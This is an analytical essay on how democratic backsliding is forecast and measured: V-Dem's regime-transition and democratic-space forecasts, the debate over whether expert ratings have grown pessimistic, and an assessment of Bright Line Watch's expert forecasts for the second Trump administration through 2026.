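For later windows, V-Dem moved the forecasts to an interactive dashboard, which shows each country's estimated risk and marks the earlier windows in which it fell. The last window on the project's page is 2022–2023, so there is no forecast for 2025, when the US score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by about a quarter. The V-Dem Institute's *Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* code repository describes the project as no longer in active development, apart from possible yearly updates. A related system at the University of Pennsylvania, which forecast changes in civic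 space from online news, has also stopped. Its US government funding ended in February 2025 and its last forecast dates from November 2024, according to DevLab's *Civic Space* page.

### Small changes that count and large ones that don't

Albania was one of the five hits in the 2017–2018 test. V-Dem moved it from liberal democracy to electoral democracy in 2017 because its score for the liberal component, which covers the courts, the legislature and civil liberties, slipped from 0.80 to 0.79, below the 0.80 minimum for a liberal democracy. A drop this small would count as a hit even if nothing important changed in Albania.

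Morgan and colleagues raised this problem themselves and answered that most of the five hits were serious, citing Togo, where the government banned protests and imprisoned opposition leaders and supporters before an election. That is a fair answer, but it addresses only the small changes that count as events. A bigger problem for forecasting executive aggrandizement is that some large changes do not count.

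Brazil's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.76 in 2009 to 0.51 in 2019, according to the V-Dem Institute. Brazil was an electoral democracy in both years, so comparing its class in those years shows no decline. Poland dropped only one class, although its index fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Under the project's rules, a low-risk forecast would have been correct for Brazil throughout the decade but wrong for Albania in 2017.

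The lines between regime classes probably also make the forecasts look more skilful than they are. A country just above a line is much more likely to cross it than a country far above it. In 2019, 22 countries were too close to the line between democracy and autocracy for V-Dem to be sure of their class. The model has V-Dem's ratings from the year before, so some of its success may come from recognising countries like these. Guessing is therefore too easy a benchmark. A harder one would be a list of the countries nearest to a line, which the model would need to beat to justify its 400 variables.

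A correct forecast can still come late, as it did for Hungary. Viktor Orbán's government passed media laws in 2010 that substantially curtailed press freedom, and by 2019 the country's Liberal Democracy Index had fallen from 0.76 to 0.40. The 2019 forecast covered only the last step from one regime category to another, years after a judge or newspaper editor would have needed a warning.

### Which variables drive a country's risk

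Users cannot learn from the dashboard why a country's forecast risk is high. According to the V-Dem Institute, the models are too complex for it to identify which variables drive the predictions, and the charts of V-Dem scores beside each forecast are meant only to describe trends.

Ferrari explains a forecast for Nicaragua without showing which variables the model relied on. The model gave the country a 10% risk of becoming a closed autocracy in 2019–2020, its highest since the forecasts began in 2011 and about twice the usual score. To explain this, Ferrari chose the three V-Dem indices that had fallen most sharply, on civil liberties, individual liberties and free expression, and connected them with police violence against protesters and attacks on journalists. Her account is plausible, and events in Nicaragua gave cause for concern, but she picked the indices for their large drops, and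 the model could have produced the same 10% from other variables.

Warode and colleagues tried to identify which variables mattered most in their own version, a gradient boosting model. Those with the most weight all concern elections: an index of whether voters elect the country's top officials, the autonomy of the election authority, and whether elections to the lower chamber had continued without interruption. If the original model relies on the same variables, it may be late in detecting decline when leaders attack the media and civil society first, but results from a different model cannot show whether the original relies on them.

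Such a list gives each variable's average importance across all countries, so it does not explain the risk in any one country. Many of V-Dem's ratings also move together, and a tree-based model may use one and leave out another that carries almost the same information. The second model, a support vector machine, did significantly better on the test years, but this ranking method does not work for it.

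The forecast gives no reason to defend a court rather than an election authority or a television station. This matters more to someone choosing which of them to defend than to a foundation that only wants to know where to send researchers, who can then find out what is wrong.

### The Democratic Space Barometer

In *2022-2023 Forecasts*, Beger, Maxwell and Morgan present V-Dem's second forecasting tool, which divides democratic life into six "spaces" and forecasts large improvements and declines in each. The International Republican Institute, a US organisation that supports democracy abroad, developed the six categories in 2016 workshops with donors and aid groups.

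| Space | V-Dem index | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Core Civil Society Index | Freedom of citizens' groups from state control and repression |
| Economic | Public Corruption Index | Bribery and theft by public employees |
| Electoral | Vertical Accountability Index | Voters' ability to hold the government to account through elections and parties |
| Governing | Horizontal Accountability Index | Courts' and legislatures' ability to hold the executive to account, and oversight of the bureaucracy and security services |
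| Individual | Equality Before the Law and Individual Liberty Index | Access to justice, property rights, freedom of movement and religion, and physical safety |
| Informational | Freedom of Expression and Alternative Sources of Information Index | Censorship, media bias, harassment of journalists and academic freedom |

Of the six spaces, the governing space most closely matches executive aggrandizement. A president who packs the courts and sidelines the legislature could lower its score while elections and civil society groups continue much as before.

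A "closing event" occurs when an index falls by at least a set amount from one year to the next, and an "opening event" when it rises by at least that amount. Beger and colleagues use past data to set this threshold separately for each space. They train 12 random forests, one for openings and one for closings in each space. For each country and space, the forests estimate the probabilities of at least one opening and at least one closing within two years, from which Beger and colleagues derive the probability of neither.

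The three figures need not add up to 100%, because a country can have both events in one window. If the risk of a closing is 20%, the chance of an opening is 10%, and the two are independent, the chance of neither is 72%. The total is then 102%, because the 2% chance of both is counted twice. When a country has high probabilities of both, Beger and colleagues suggest that it may be at a crossroads and a good place for outside help. Alternatively, its scores may just vary widely from year to year, perhaps because the experts disagree.

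This design avoids the problem with Albania, because a fall of 0.01 in an index would not normally count as a closing event, while a large fall would count wherever the country stood on the scale. But it has the same weakness as the six-point Polity rule, since a leader who stayed just under the threshold every year would never cause a closing event. Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions would eventually register that decline if it moved the country into another regime class. Because the two tools miss different cases, someone worried about gradual aggrandizement would want to use both.

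The accuracy of the governing forecasts is much less clear. The dashboard gives probabilities and rankings but no accuracy scores for any of the six spaces. CEPPS, a US-funded consortium of democracy organisations, built a toolkit around the forecasts called *The Closing Space Barometer*, which leaves the evaluation to a separate technical report. The 0.45 from V-Dem's other project cannot be used instead, because the governing forecasts predict a different event, a large one-year drop in a single index. This may well be harder to predict, since there is no fixed threshold that would make the countries closest to it obvious candidates.

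Without such a score, the dashboard's labels could mislead. It sorts the 169 countries into five equal groups, from "Highest" to "Lowest" risk of a closing, so about 34 countries are always labeled "Highest", even in a year when few are in real danger. The probabilities are more informative, but their usefulness depends on calibration, which the dashboard does not report either.

CEPPS intended the forecasts for aid workers planning programmes, and the separate spaces make them more useful for that purpose. An agency could see that a country's main risk lay in the media rather than the courts and hire accordingly. It would still have to find out which leader, law or institution was behind the risk.

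### Monthly forecasts by type of breakdown

Both V-Dem tools work with calendar years, and neither separates a coup from a president's gradual takeover. Djuve addresses both problems in *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, a 2025 conference paper. She forecasts regime breakdown in every country, month by month, over the next three years. Besides an overall forecast, she has separate models for coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and "incumbent-guided liberalization".

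Her models can be trained on the Historical Regimes Data, a far longer record than V-Dem's forecasts use. The data cover more than 230 years and over 2,000 regime changes, and include when and how each regime ended. She starts with a small set of predictors that earlier research had linked to regime change, compares the results with those from other groups of variables, and combines the models for the final forecasts.

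However, the types fit executive aggrandizement less well than their names suggest. In incumbent-guided liberalization, the people in power open up their own regime, which is the opposite of aggrandizement. Self-coups are closer, but they are abrupt, so Orbán's Hungary would not qualify.

Self-coups in democracies are also rare. Bermeo's single case between 2000 and 2013, with about 100 democracies in the world, is roughly one in 17,000 country-months. At that rate, even a very good model could raise hundreds of false alarms for each self-coup it caught. Djuve's abstract describes the models as high-performing but gives no scores, either overall or for the breakdowns that leaders cause themselves. It therefore doesn't show whether monthly data make those breakdowns easier to predict.

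Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, found that coups and "incumbent-guided transformations" were the two most common ways for a regime to end. The second group includes more than liberalization, because it covers regimes that their own leaders changed into something else. The underlying data may therefore support a separate forecast for transformations that concentrate power, which would be closer to executive aggrandizement than any of Djuve's four types. But it would estimate the risk that a leader completes the change of regime, and the weakening of courts and legislatures might have begun years before.

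## Whether expert ratings of democracy are biased

V-Dem trains its forecasting models on expert ratings and checks the forecasts against later ratings. If the experts became more pessimistic, a model could correctly predict that a country's score would fall even though nothing in the country had changed.

If experts become harsher on a country over time, forecasters may see a false decline in its score. A constant bias would do little harm, because it would make the score too low every year without creating a decline. The evidence suggests that any growth in bias over the past decade was far smaller than the declines V-Dem recorded in Hungary or the United States. But it may have been large enough to explain much of the small average decline across the world, and to push some countries over a threshold.

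### Little and Meng's case against the ratings

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (April 2024), Little and Meng questioned whether the world was becoming less democratic. They collected facts that any qualified observer should record the same way, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. Leaders who weaken courts and the media usually want to stay in power, so if more of them were succeeding, incumbents should lose less often and win by more.

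Little and Meng found no sign of this. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since 2000, and winners' shares of votes and seats have shrunk. Bans on opposition parties did not become more common. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders tried to evade a term limit in 60 of the 234 cases where one required them to leave, and they succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists after about 2000 but murders of journalists fell after about 2008.

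The researchers then averaged 12 indicators into one index, nine about elections and three about constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal. The index mostly kept rising slowly after 2000, while the average ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House, a US organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, fell modestly.

Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that these facts miss, or experts may have become harsher. Little and Meng accept that both may be true, but they think harsher ratings explain at least some of the gap. News coverage of backsliding grew rapidly in the 2010s, so an expert may hear about more abuses even if leaders commit no more of them. Experts' standards may also have risen. Little and Meng cite Christopher Fariss, who argued that human rights monitors had become better at finding abuses, which made governments look worse.

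Treisman, in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, supports the view that expert ratings may be biased and suggests some psychological causes. One is that Orbán and Erdoğan are now such familiar examples that when another politician attacks the press, people easily see the start of the same process, even though many politicians attack the press without destroying democracy. Treisman offers these ideas as hypotheses and presents no evidence that they affect V-Dem's raters. But his point about base rates applies to any early warning system, because a sign that precedes most breakdowns is of little use if it is also common in healthy democracies.

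### How V-Dem combines its raters

V-Dem's experts answer most questions on a scale of four or five points. Two experts who agree about an election may still score it differently because one is stricter about what deserves a 3. Little and Meng report that the typical spread among experts answering the same question is 20–25% of the scale, or almost one point.

V-Dem combines its experts' answers with a statistical model instead of simply averaging them. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) treats the real situation in a country as a hidden quantity that each expert observes imperfectly. The model estimates how strict each expert is and adjusts for it. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings tend to move in the opposite direction from everyone else's.

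The model then produces a best estimate and a range, which is wider when the experts disagree. For the US Liberal Democracy Index in 2025, V-Dem gives a 68% range of 0.51 to 0.62.

V-Dem's model handles individual bias well. If one of five experts becomes more pessimistic, the model will probably discount that expert's ratings. But if all five become stricter together, it will probably treat the change as a real decline in the country. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include several of V-Dem's leaders, acknowledge this limit in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. The published uncertainty range does not reveal this shared bias either, because experts who have all become too pessimistic can still agree closely.

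Knutsen and colleagues rely on other safeguards against shared pessimism. Experts rate specific matters, such as election violence, rather than "democracy", and V-Dem defines what each answer means. Most experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate, so they should know whether it is an exception to a global trend. Pessimism would have to affect most of a country's experts on many separate questions to lower its overall score much.

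### What election results miss

Knutsen and colleagues also argue that Little and Meng's factual indicators are poor at detecting the kind of decline that matters most today. One of the 12 indicators gives a legislature the top score for competition as long as the largest party has less than 75% of the seats, so Rafael Correa's 73% majority in Ecuador would have received the top score.

The combined index produces some strange results. Turkey scores better in 1980, the year of a military coup, than in any year since. China has a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, largely because its constitution limited presidential terms and most of the election indicators were missing.

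Little and Meng warned against using the index for individual countries, but a noisy measure can still show a trend when averaged over many countries. Averaging does not help, however, if the indicators leave out courts and civil liberties in every country.

Missing data could also hide a decline in democracy. Knutsen and colleagues found that countries were more likely to lack data for these indicators when their V-Dem scores were falling. The concern is reasonable, but this evidence for it relies partly on the ratings in dispute.

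In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a reply to their critics, Little and Meng point out that none of the critics disputes the election results. They ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer. One possible answer they raise is that voters punish leaders who try to weaken rights. If so, stable election results are compatible with a good deal of executive aggrandizement, and an incumbent's defeat does not prove that earlier warnings were wrong.

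In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues compared ratings with facts. They trained a random forest to reproduce each organisation's scores from 26 observable facts, mostly about elections, using only years before 2000. They then used it to predict scores for 2000–2022. Pessimism that experts developed after 2000 could not affect these predictions.

| Average across 167 countries (0 to 1) | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
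|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| Predicted from observable facts | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Predicted from observable facts | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

The predictions also decline, but only slightly and only after 2017. Freedom House's scores are far below them. Weitzel and colleagues suspect the gap reflects changes around 2006, when Freedom House reworded some questions and hired many more analysts. V-Dem's scores are much closer to the predictions, with a gap of 0.048 in 2022. They fall outside the margin of error only in the last few years.

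That gap varies by country. V-Dem's experts marked down Hungary, India and Turkey, among others, more than the facts predicted. The experts may have been too harsh, or they may have noticed pressure on judges and journalists that does not appear in election data. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters most in countries like these, where leaders often leave elections in place while weakening other checks.

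### Looking for pessimism among experts

If general pessimism among experts were lowering all the ratings, most countries' ratings should fall together. Knutsen and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2022 the Electoral Democracy Index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11, and did not change significantly in more than 100. Yearly changes have also become less similar across countries. Ratings of censorship and the repression of civil society were among the most likely to fall, while ratings of vote buying and electoral authorities' capacity were among the least likely.

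Large declines in some countries' ratings and none in others' are good evidence against a bias that affects every country equally. They are weaker evidence against a bias concentrated in countries already in the news, which would produce the same pattern.

In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) looked for pessimistic bias in 19 waves of Bright Line Watch surveys, which most of them help run. Political scientists who often took the surveys rated US democracy about the same as those who rarely did. In October 2022, political scientists who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly rated it 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 among those who didn't use Twitter.

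A mid-2023 survey of 544 political scientists included direct questions about V-Dem. Forty-four had served as V-Dem coders and another 16 had declined an invitation to do so. These 60 gave higher average ratings than the uninvited experts for 12 of 13 countries, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

V-Dem does not seem to recruit unusually gloomy political scientists. But Little and Meng suspect that experts in general have changed over time, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that comparing experts with one another cannot detect a change they all share. They also compared experts with the American public, which consistently rated US democracy about 10 points lower, but the public may have become too pessimistic as well. Bright Line Watch's experts have tended to overestimate the chance of bad events, but forecasting an event is a different task from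 rating present conditions.

### The 2025 survey of V-Dem's own raters

The most direct evidence comes from *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a short survey added to V-Dem's 2024 coding round. About 20% of the eligible experts (334) completed it. Of these, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected further decline. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about the country they knew best.

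To test whether how experts see democracy around the world affects how they see it in their own country, Marquardt and colleagues randomly chose about half of the experts to answer the question about the world first. The rest answered the question about their own country first. The researchers also asked about restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with global democracy.

| Average answer (0 = substantial decline, 1 = substantial improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
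|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

When experts thought about global democracy first, they became significantly more pessimistic about restaurants but not about democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts' general mood doesn't affect their judgments about their own subject. The result only weakly supports that interpretation, because the two effects did not differ significantly.

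The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers calculated that a sample of this size would detect a true difference of 0.05 only about a third of the time. The question order only reminded experts of something they already believed, so the experiment could not show how years of alarming news might affect their ratings.

The experts' actual ratings are more informative about the size of any bias. Marquardt and colleagues measured how much each expert's ratings of their main country changed between about 2012 and 2023. They compared experts who rated the same country, with each question scaled from 0 to 1. On the questions behind the Liberal Democracy Index, the ratings of experts most optimistic about the world changed by 0.09 more in a positive direction than those of the most pessimistic. The gap was larger, at 0.16, between experts most optimistic and most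 pessimistic about their own country.

Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most. That is true of any single rating, since the changes vary widely between countries and questions, but it is less clear for the average change. The experts' mean view of the global trend was 0.18, where 0.5 is neutral. If the correlation between their global views and their rating changes were entirely causal, making the experts neutral would raise the average change by about 0.03 (0.32 × 0.09). The average decline they recorded on these questions was also about 0.03, so pessimism could in principle account for all of it.

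The true effect is probably smaller than this, because some experts may have become pessimistic about the world after watching their own country decline. But the calculation would miss any rise in standards that affected optimists and pessimists equally.

Small biases can also add up when V-Dem combines its ratings. According to Coppedge and colleagues, the Electoral Democracy Index is halfway between a weighted average of five components and their product. A country with universal suffrage and elected officials that scores 0.9 on the other three components and on the liberal component would have an Electoral Democracy Index of 0.83 and a Liberal Democracy Index of 0.74. If bias lowered each of those four scores by 0.03, the indices would fall to 0.78 and 0.68.

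This is a rough guide, since the component scores do not move exactly in step with the experts' answers. But a fall of 0.05 in the Electoral Democracy Index is close to the gap that Weitzel and colleagues found by a completely different method, and is half of the 0.10 needed for an episode of autocratization. A bias of this size is too small to explain the falls in Hungary (0.36 on the Liberal Democracy Index) or the United States (0.18).

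### Revised scores and backtests

Some revisions of V-Dem's past scores come from experts correcting their earlier ratings. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 editions and found that fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores on any of the questions behind the Electoral Democracy Index. Those who did were not consistently more pessimistic about the past.

New experts are probably a more important source of revisions. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new recruits who rate recent years to also rate selected earlier dates, going back to 1900. Considering a longer period should make them less likely to overreact to recent news. But someone who joined in 2024 and rates Hungary in 2009 knows what Orbán did later, which may influence the rating. New ratings can also change the model's estimate of how strict or reliable each expert is, so old scores may change even if no expert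 revises an answer.

This kind of hindsight can make a model look more accurate in a backtest than it should. If recently recruited experts gave Hungary's courts a lower score for 2009 because they knew what came later, the model would find a warning sign that was not in the data in 2009. Nobody seems to have measured how much this improves the results of V-Dem's own tests.

Knutsen and colleagues also used V-Dem's 2015 edition, so a researcher could check this fairly easily by training the model on each edition as originally released, starting around then, and comparing the results with V-Dem's published tests. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) also offers the individual experts' ratings, which would help show how much of each revision came from newly recruited experts.

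### Slow, legal erosion

Both sides accept that the world average has changed little on any measure and that some democracies have declined badly. Little and Meng name Hungary and Venezuela. The dispute therefore gives forecasters little reason to doubt V-Dem's largest declines, but good reason to be careful with small ones. For example, a slightly harsher group of experts could alone have caused Albania's change of class in 2017.

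Rating errors that barely change the world average can still seriously distort a forecasting record. Little and Meng calculate that if experts wrongly marked down 10 of 200 countries by a fifth of the scale, the average would fall by only 0.01. Those errors could create as many as ten false events, compared with only 14 falls in regime class that V-Dem recorded in 2017–2018.

Expert bias is hardest to distinguish from real decline when erosion is slow and legal. Suppose a president replaces retiring judges with loyalists and moves state advertising away from critical newspapers. Election results may not change for years, so expert judgment is the main evidence. If these actions lower the country's score by 0.01 a year, the real decline over a decade is 0.10. If experts' standards also became harsher by 0.05 over that decade, the decline would appear to be 0.15. In a country where nothing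 had happened, the same shift in standards would look like the early stages of erosion.

Experts can also be too optimistic at this stage, as even Erdoğan's critics were about some of his early reforms.

Researchers could detect changing standards by having experts rate the same invented countries every few years. V-Dem already uses invented cases, called anchoring vignettes, to compare experts with one another. If ratings of an unchanged description fell over time, the experts must have become stricter. The test would not show whether they were hearing about more abuses in real countries.

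To tell whether a lower score followed a new law or a harsher view of an old one, researchers need a record of the facts behind each rating. V-Dem's experts give scores without noting these facts, as Maerz points out in a proposal for a pilot study on the 2026 data. In the pilot, language models would gather referenced background information for each country and question, and the experts would check it. The models might still find more abuses where journalists were looking hardest, so the pilot would need to include some countries that rarely make the news.

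## Bright Line Watch's expert forecasts for the United States

Bright Line Watch has collected forecasts of specific events from hundreds of political scientists at a time, such as a forecast that the Senate's parliamentarian will lose her job by June. These forecasts are easier to check than democracy ratings because their outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion of American democracy. On average, the experts have greatly overestimated the chance of bad events, but they have been good at judging which ones are most likely. A correction for their pessimism worked very well on the events used to devise it and has had mixed results since.

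### Who answers and what they forecast

The group's name comes from a question about voters that co-director John Carey recalled in Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025). He had asked whether any transgression would go too far for both Democrats and Republicans.

Bright Line Watch's *Our Work* reports that the first survey, in February 2017, went to 9,820 political science faculty at 511 American institutions, and that 1,571 (16%) replied. The group has since run one to four surveys a year, and the 30th was in October 2026. Recent surveys have drawn roughly 500 to 750 experts. The mailing list covers faculty at institutions that appear in the programme of the American Political Science Association's conference. Many of them study other countries or political theory, so an "expert" here is a professional political scientist who may have no special knowledge of American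 institutions and no practice at forecasting.

The surveys ask experts to rate US democracy from 0 to 100, to say how well the country meets particular democratic principles, and to judge whether recent events threaten democracy. Many also ask for the probability of future events.

The wording of these events has become much more precise. In November 2024, experts forecast whether the Trump administration would direct the Department of Justice to investigate "Joe Biden or another leading Democrat", with no deadline and no definition of a leading Democrat. Three months later, Bright Line Watch began sharing questions with Metaculus. In the new version, experts forecast whether the department would announce before 2026 that it was investigating or prosecuting a Democrat who had served as president, vice president, congressional leader, whip or impeachment manager. This version is much easier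 to score, but it describes a different event, since a president can order an investigation that the department never announces.

### Too much pessimism

In December 2024, Bright Line Watch checked its older forecasts with Andrew Little, Meng's co-author on the critique of expert ratings. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* covers 69 possible events that were clearly bad for democracy and had known outcomes, drawn from four surveys. One was a disputed election leading to violence that killed more than ten people. On average, 254 experts had forecast each event.

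The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. The gap was widest in October 2024, when the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

The October result probably exaggerates the problem. At least some of the forecasts concerned how Trump would behave if the vote count went against him, such as whether he would attack the late shift towards Democrats as officials counted mail ballots. He won, so he had little reason to attack the shift. One election result could therefore make several forecasts wrong. Little acknowledges that the outcomes are almost certainly correlated, which makes it hard to calculate a margin of error, but he notes that the experts were too pessimistic in all four surveys.

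Experts on American politics made the most accurate forecasts. They were the least pessimistic, though they still overstated the risk by almost 20 percentage points. Their mean squared error was just under 0.20, compared with 0.25 for guessing 50% every time. Specialists in international relations, political theory and comparative politics did somewhat worse. People in other subfields or outside political science did worst, and were only slightly more accurate than guessing 50%.

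Experts who rated US democracy poorly also made less accurate forecasts. Little sorted each survey's experts into four equal groups by their rating of the country, and the lowest group's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than guessing 50% for every event. The other three groups were less pessimistic and more accurate. Experts who had completed ten or more surveys were also less pessimistic and more accurate than those who had completed one or two.

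The groups with smaller errors in these comparisons may not have known more about which events would happen. Most of the events did not happen, so anyone who gave lower probabilities to every event would usually have had a smaller error. The accuracy study does not report a score such as AUC-ROC, which ignores the overall level of the forecasts and would show whether specialists in American politics were also better at distinguishing the events that happened from those that did not.

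### Two ways to correct the forecasts

Little tried two corrections. One replaces individual forecasts with the median forecast, so that mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If five experts give an event 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 95%, the median is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the highest forecast were 65% instead of 95%.

The other correction adjusts for pessimism using the outcomes of similar past forecasts. When individual experts gave an event less than a 10% chance, their average forecast was 5% and the events happened 3% of the time, so small probabilities needed only a slight correction. Larger ones needed much more, since events that experts put at 40–50% happened less than a quarter of the time and those they put above 90% happened 61% of the time. Little fitted a smooth curve through results like these and used it to convert each stated probability into a more realistic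 one. He fitted a separate curve for the medians.

| Mean squared error | Before adjusting for pessimism | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median forecast | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Of the events, 22% happened, so someone who gave every event a 22% chance would have had an error of about 0.17. The typical individual expert did worse, and the unadjusted median only matched it. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because nobody knew the 22% in advance, but it shows how much their pessimism added to their error.

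The adjusted median, at 0.10, is clearly better than the base rate, but this figure probably overstates the forecasts' accuracy. Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events on which he measured the error, and he reports no test on events left out of the fit. A flexible curve can fit noise in a sample this small. A fairer test would leave out one survey at a time, fit the curve to the other three, and score the adjusted forecasts from the omitted survey.

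Even without adjustment, the median forecasts were quite informative. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, only one happened, the indictment of Hunter Biden by the end of 2023. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 happened. If 22% of all 69 events happened, or about 15, then only about one of the 13 events with medians between 50% and 75% did. On this record, a median of 80% was a much stronger sign that an event would happen than a median of 60%.

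### Forecasts for Trump's second term

Nine forecasts from November 2024 offer a test on new events. Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) reports the raw medians and describes how the adjustment changed them, but it gives exact adjusted figures only for the board to remove generals and for the parliamentarian. The ranges in the table are inferred from those two figures, assuming that the adjusted probability rises steadily with the raw one.

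| Event | Raw median | Adjusted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department told to suspend a prosecution over the 2020 election or January 6 | 98% | About the same | Happened |
| Trump pardons himself | 79% | Above 50% | Open |
| Justice Department told to investigate Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% | Above 50% | Happened, on a plain reading |
| Board created to review and remove generals | 70% | 41% | Open |
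| Millions of undocumented immigrants deported | 67% | 14–41% | Open |
| Federal Communications Commission used to challenge a broadcast licence | 65% | 14–41% | Arguable |
| Tens of thousands of civil servants fired | 63% | 14–41% | Happened |
| Senate parliamentarian removed by 30 June 2025 | 50% | 14% | Did not happen |
| Trump tries to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% | 14% or less | Open |

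The adjustment most clearly improved the forecast about the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, who was still in her post at the end of June 2025. The adjusted forecast of 14% has a squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the raw forecast of 50%.

The adjustment made the forecast of mass firings less accurate. By March 2025, court filings showed that federal agencies had dismissed roughly 25,000 probationary workers, although judges ordered many of them reinstated. The raw forecast of 63% has a squared error of 0.14, compared with at least 0.35 for the adjusted forecast. The difference cancels out most of the adjustment's gain on the parliamentarian.

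Two other events that both versions had rated as likely also happened. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) records that Trump pardoned nearly everyone charged over the January 6 attack, and he also ordered the attorney general to seek dismissal of pending cases. Later in 2025 he publicly told Attorney General Pam Bondi to prosecute his political enemies. His message named Senator Adam Schiff, who had managed his first impeachment, so it seems fair to count this as an order to investigate a leading Democrat.

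Across these four events, the raw medians have a mean squared error of 0.11. The adjusted medians have an error between 0.11 and 0.25, depending on the values inside the ranges. So the adjusted forecasts have at best matched the raw ones so far, and have probably done worse.

This is weak evidence against it, though, because eight of the nine events had no deadline before the end of Trump's term. Forecasts of these events can be scored as soon as the event happens, but if it never happens, they can't be scored until January 2029. An early tally therefore includes too many events that happened, which favours higher forecasts. If Trump never pardons himself, creates the board or tries to stay in office, the adjusted forecasts could still prove more accurate.

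Some questions from February 2025 give a fairer comparison because they had to resolve by the end of that year. The experts' raw medians were 67% for an announcement that a senior Democrat was being investigated or prosecuted, 51% for Trump invoking the Insurrection Act, which allows a president to use troops inside the country, and 40% for Trump using his constitutional power to adjourn Congress. None of these happened. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) lists a very similar question about a senior Democrat, which covers both 2025 and 2026, as still unresolved in August 2026.

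The raw forecasts for these three events have a mean squared error of 0.29, worse than answering 50% each time. Adjusting them in line with the November figures would reduce the error to roughly 0.07. But the events are not a random sample, because Bright Line Watch singled them out as ones its experts rated much more likely than Metaculus forecasters did. The adjusted expert forecasts were lower than those on Metaculus for two other events, the confirmation of Kash Patel as FBI director and the passage of new voting rules by at least one chamber of Congress, both of which happened in the first half of 2025.

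The adjustment seems to remove a real bias but can go too far. This may be because Little fitted it to forecasts made between 2020 and 2024, when Trump was out of office for most of the time. A sitting president can bring about many of the events on the November 2024 list by giving an order, so experts' pessimism about them may well have been less excessive.

The wording of an event can also obscure the outcome that matters. In February 2025 the administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers without creating a special board to remove generals. If no such board ever appears, the 41% forecast will score better than the 70% one, even though the experts' underlying worry was reasonable. In January 2025 the communications commission's new chairman revived complaints against local stations of three national networks. It is unclear whether this counts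 as challenging a licence, because the question did not define the term.

### Attempts and successes

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch began to separate the chance that someone tries to weaken a democratic check from the chance that the attempt succeeds. This distinction is especially useful for executive aggrandizement, because courts block some attempts and allow others.

If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a senior Democrat in 2027–2028, experts gave a 79% chance of charges in the first such case but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. If the president or another official told federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order, the experts gave a 43% chance that nobody would carry out the order before Inauguration Day 2029.

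Bright Line Watch multiplies the probability of an attempt by the probability that the attempt succeeds to get an overall risk. For a senior Democrat facing charges, the result is 39%. The group adjusts only the first probability for pessimism, because it has no past forecasts of success to compare with outcomes. If the experts are as pessimistic about successes as they have been about attempts, the overall risks are too high.

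### The fall in 2025 and the partial recovery

The experts' 0–100 ratings of US democracy are separate from their forecasts and cannot be checked against an outside fact. The ratings stayed between 61 and 70 from 2017 to 2024, then fell steeply within weeks of Trump's return to office.

| Survey | Average rating of US democracy | Average rating expected for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 69 | 48, if Trump won |
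| November 2024 | 67 | 53 |
| February 2025 | 55 | 47 |
| April 2025 | 53 | |
| September 2025 | 54 | |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 | |
| February–March 2026 | 57 | 56 |
| July 2026 | 60 | |

In November 2024, the experts expected ratings to fall 14 points by 2027. Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump's second first 100 days* (2025), based on a survey of 760 political scientists, reports that ratings had already fallen by exactly that much by April 2025. The experts had badly misjudged the speed of the fall, and anyone who used their forecast to plan a response would have expected to have two years.

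The experts did not foresee the recovery. In February 2025, with the rating already at 55, they expected it to drop to 47 by 2027, but by July 2026 it had risen to 60. That was the highest rating of Trump's second term and statistically no different from the lowest of his first. The next survey polled 492 experts on 3–17 October 2026, and Bright Line Watch (2026) says in its introduction to that survey that ratings stabilised and then partially rebounded in late 2025 and 2026. The forecast for 2027 could still come true, but only if the rating falls again by almost as much as it did in early 2025.

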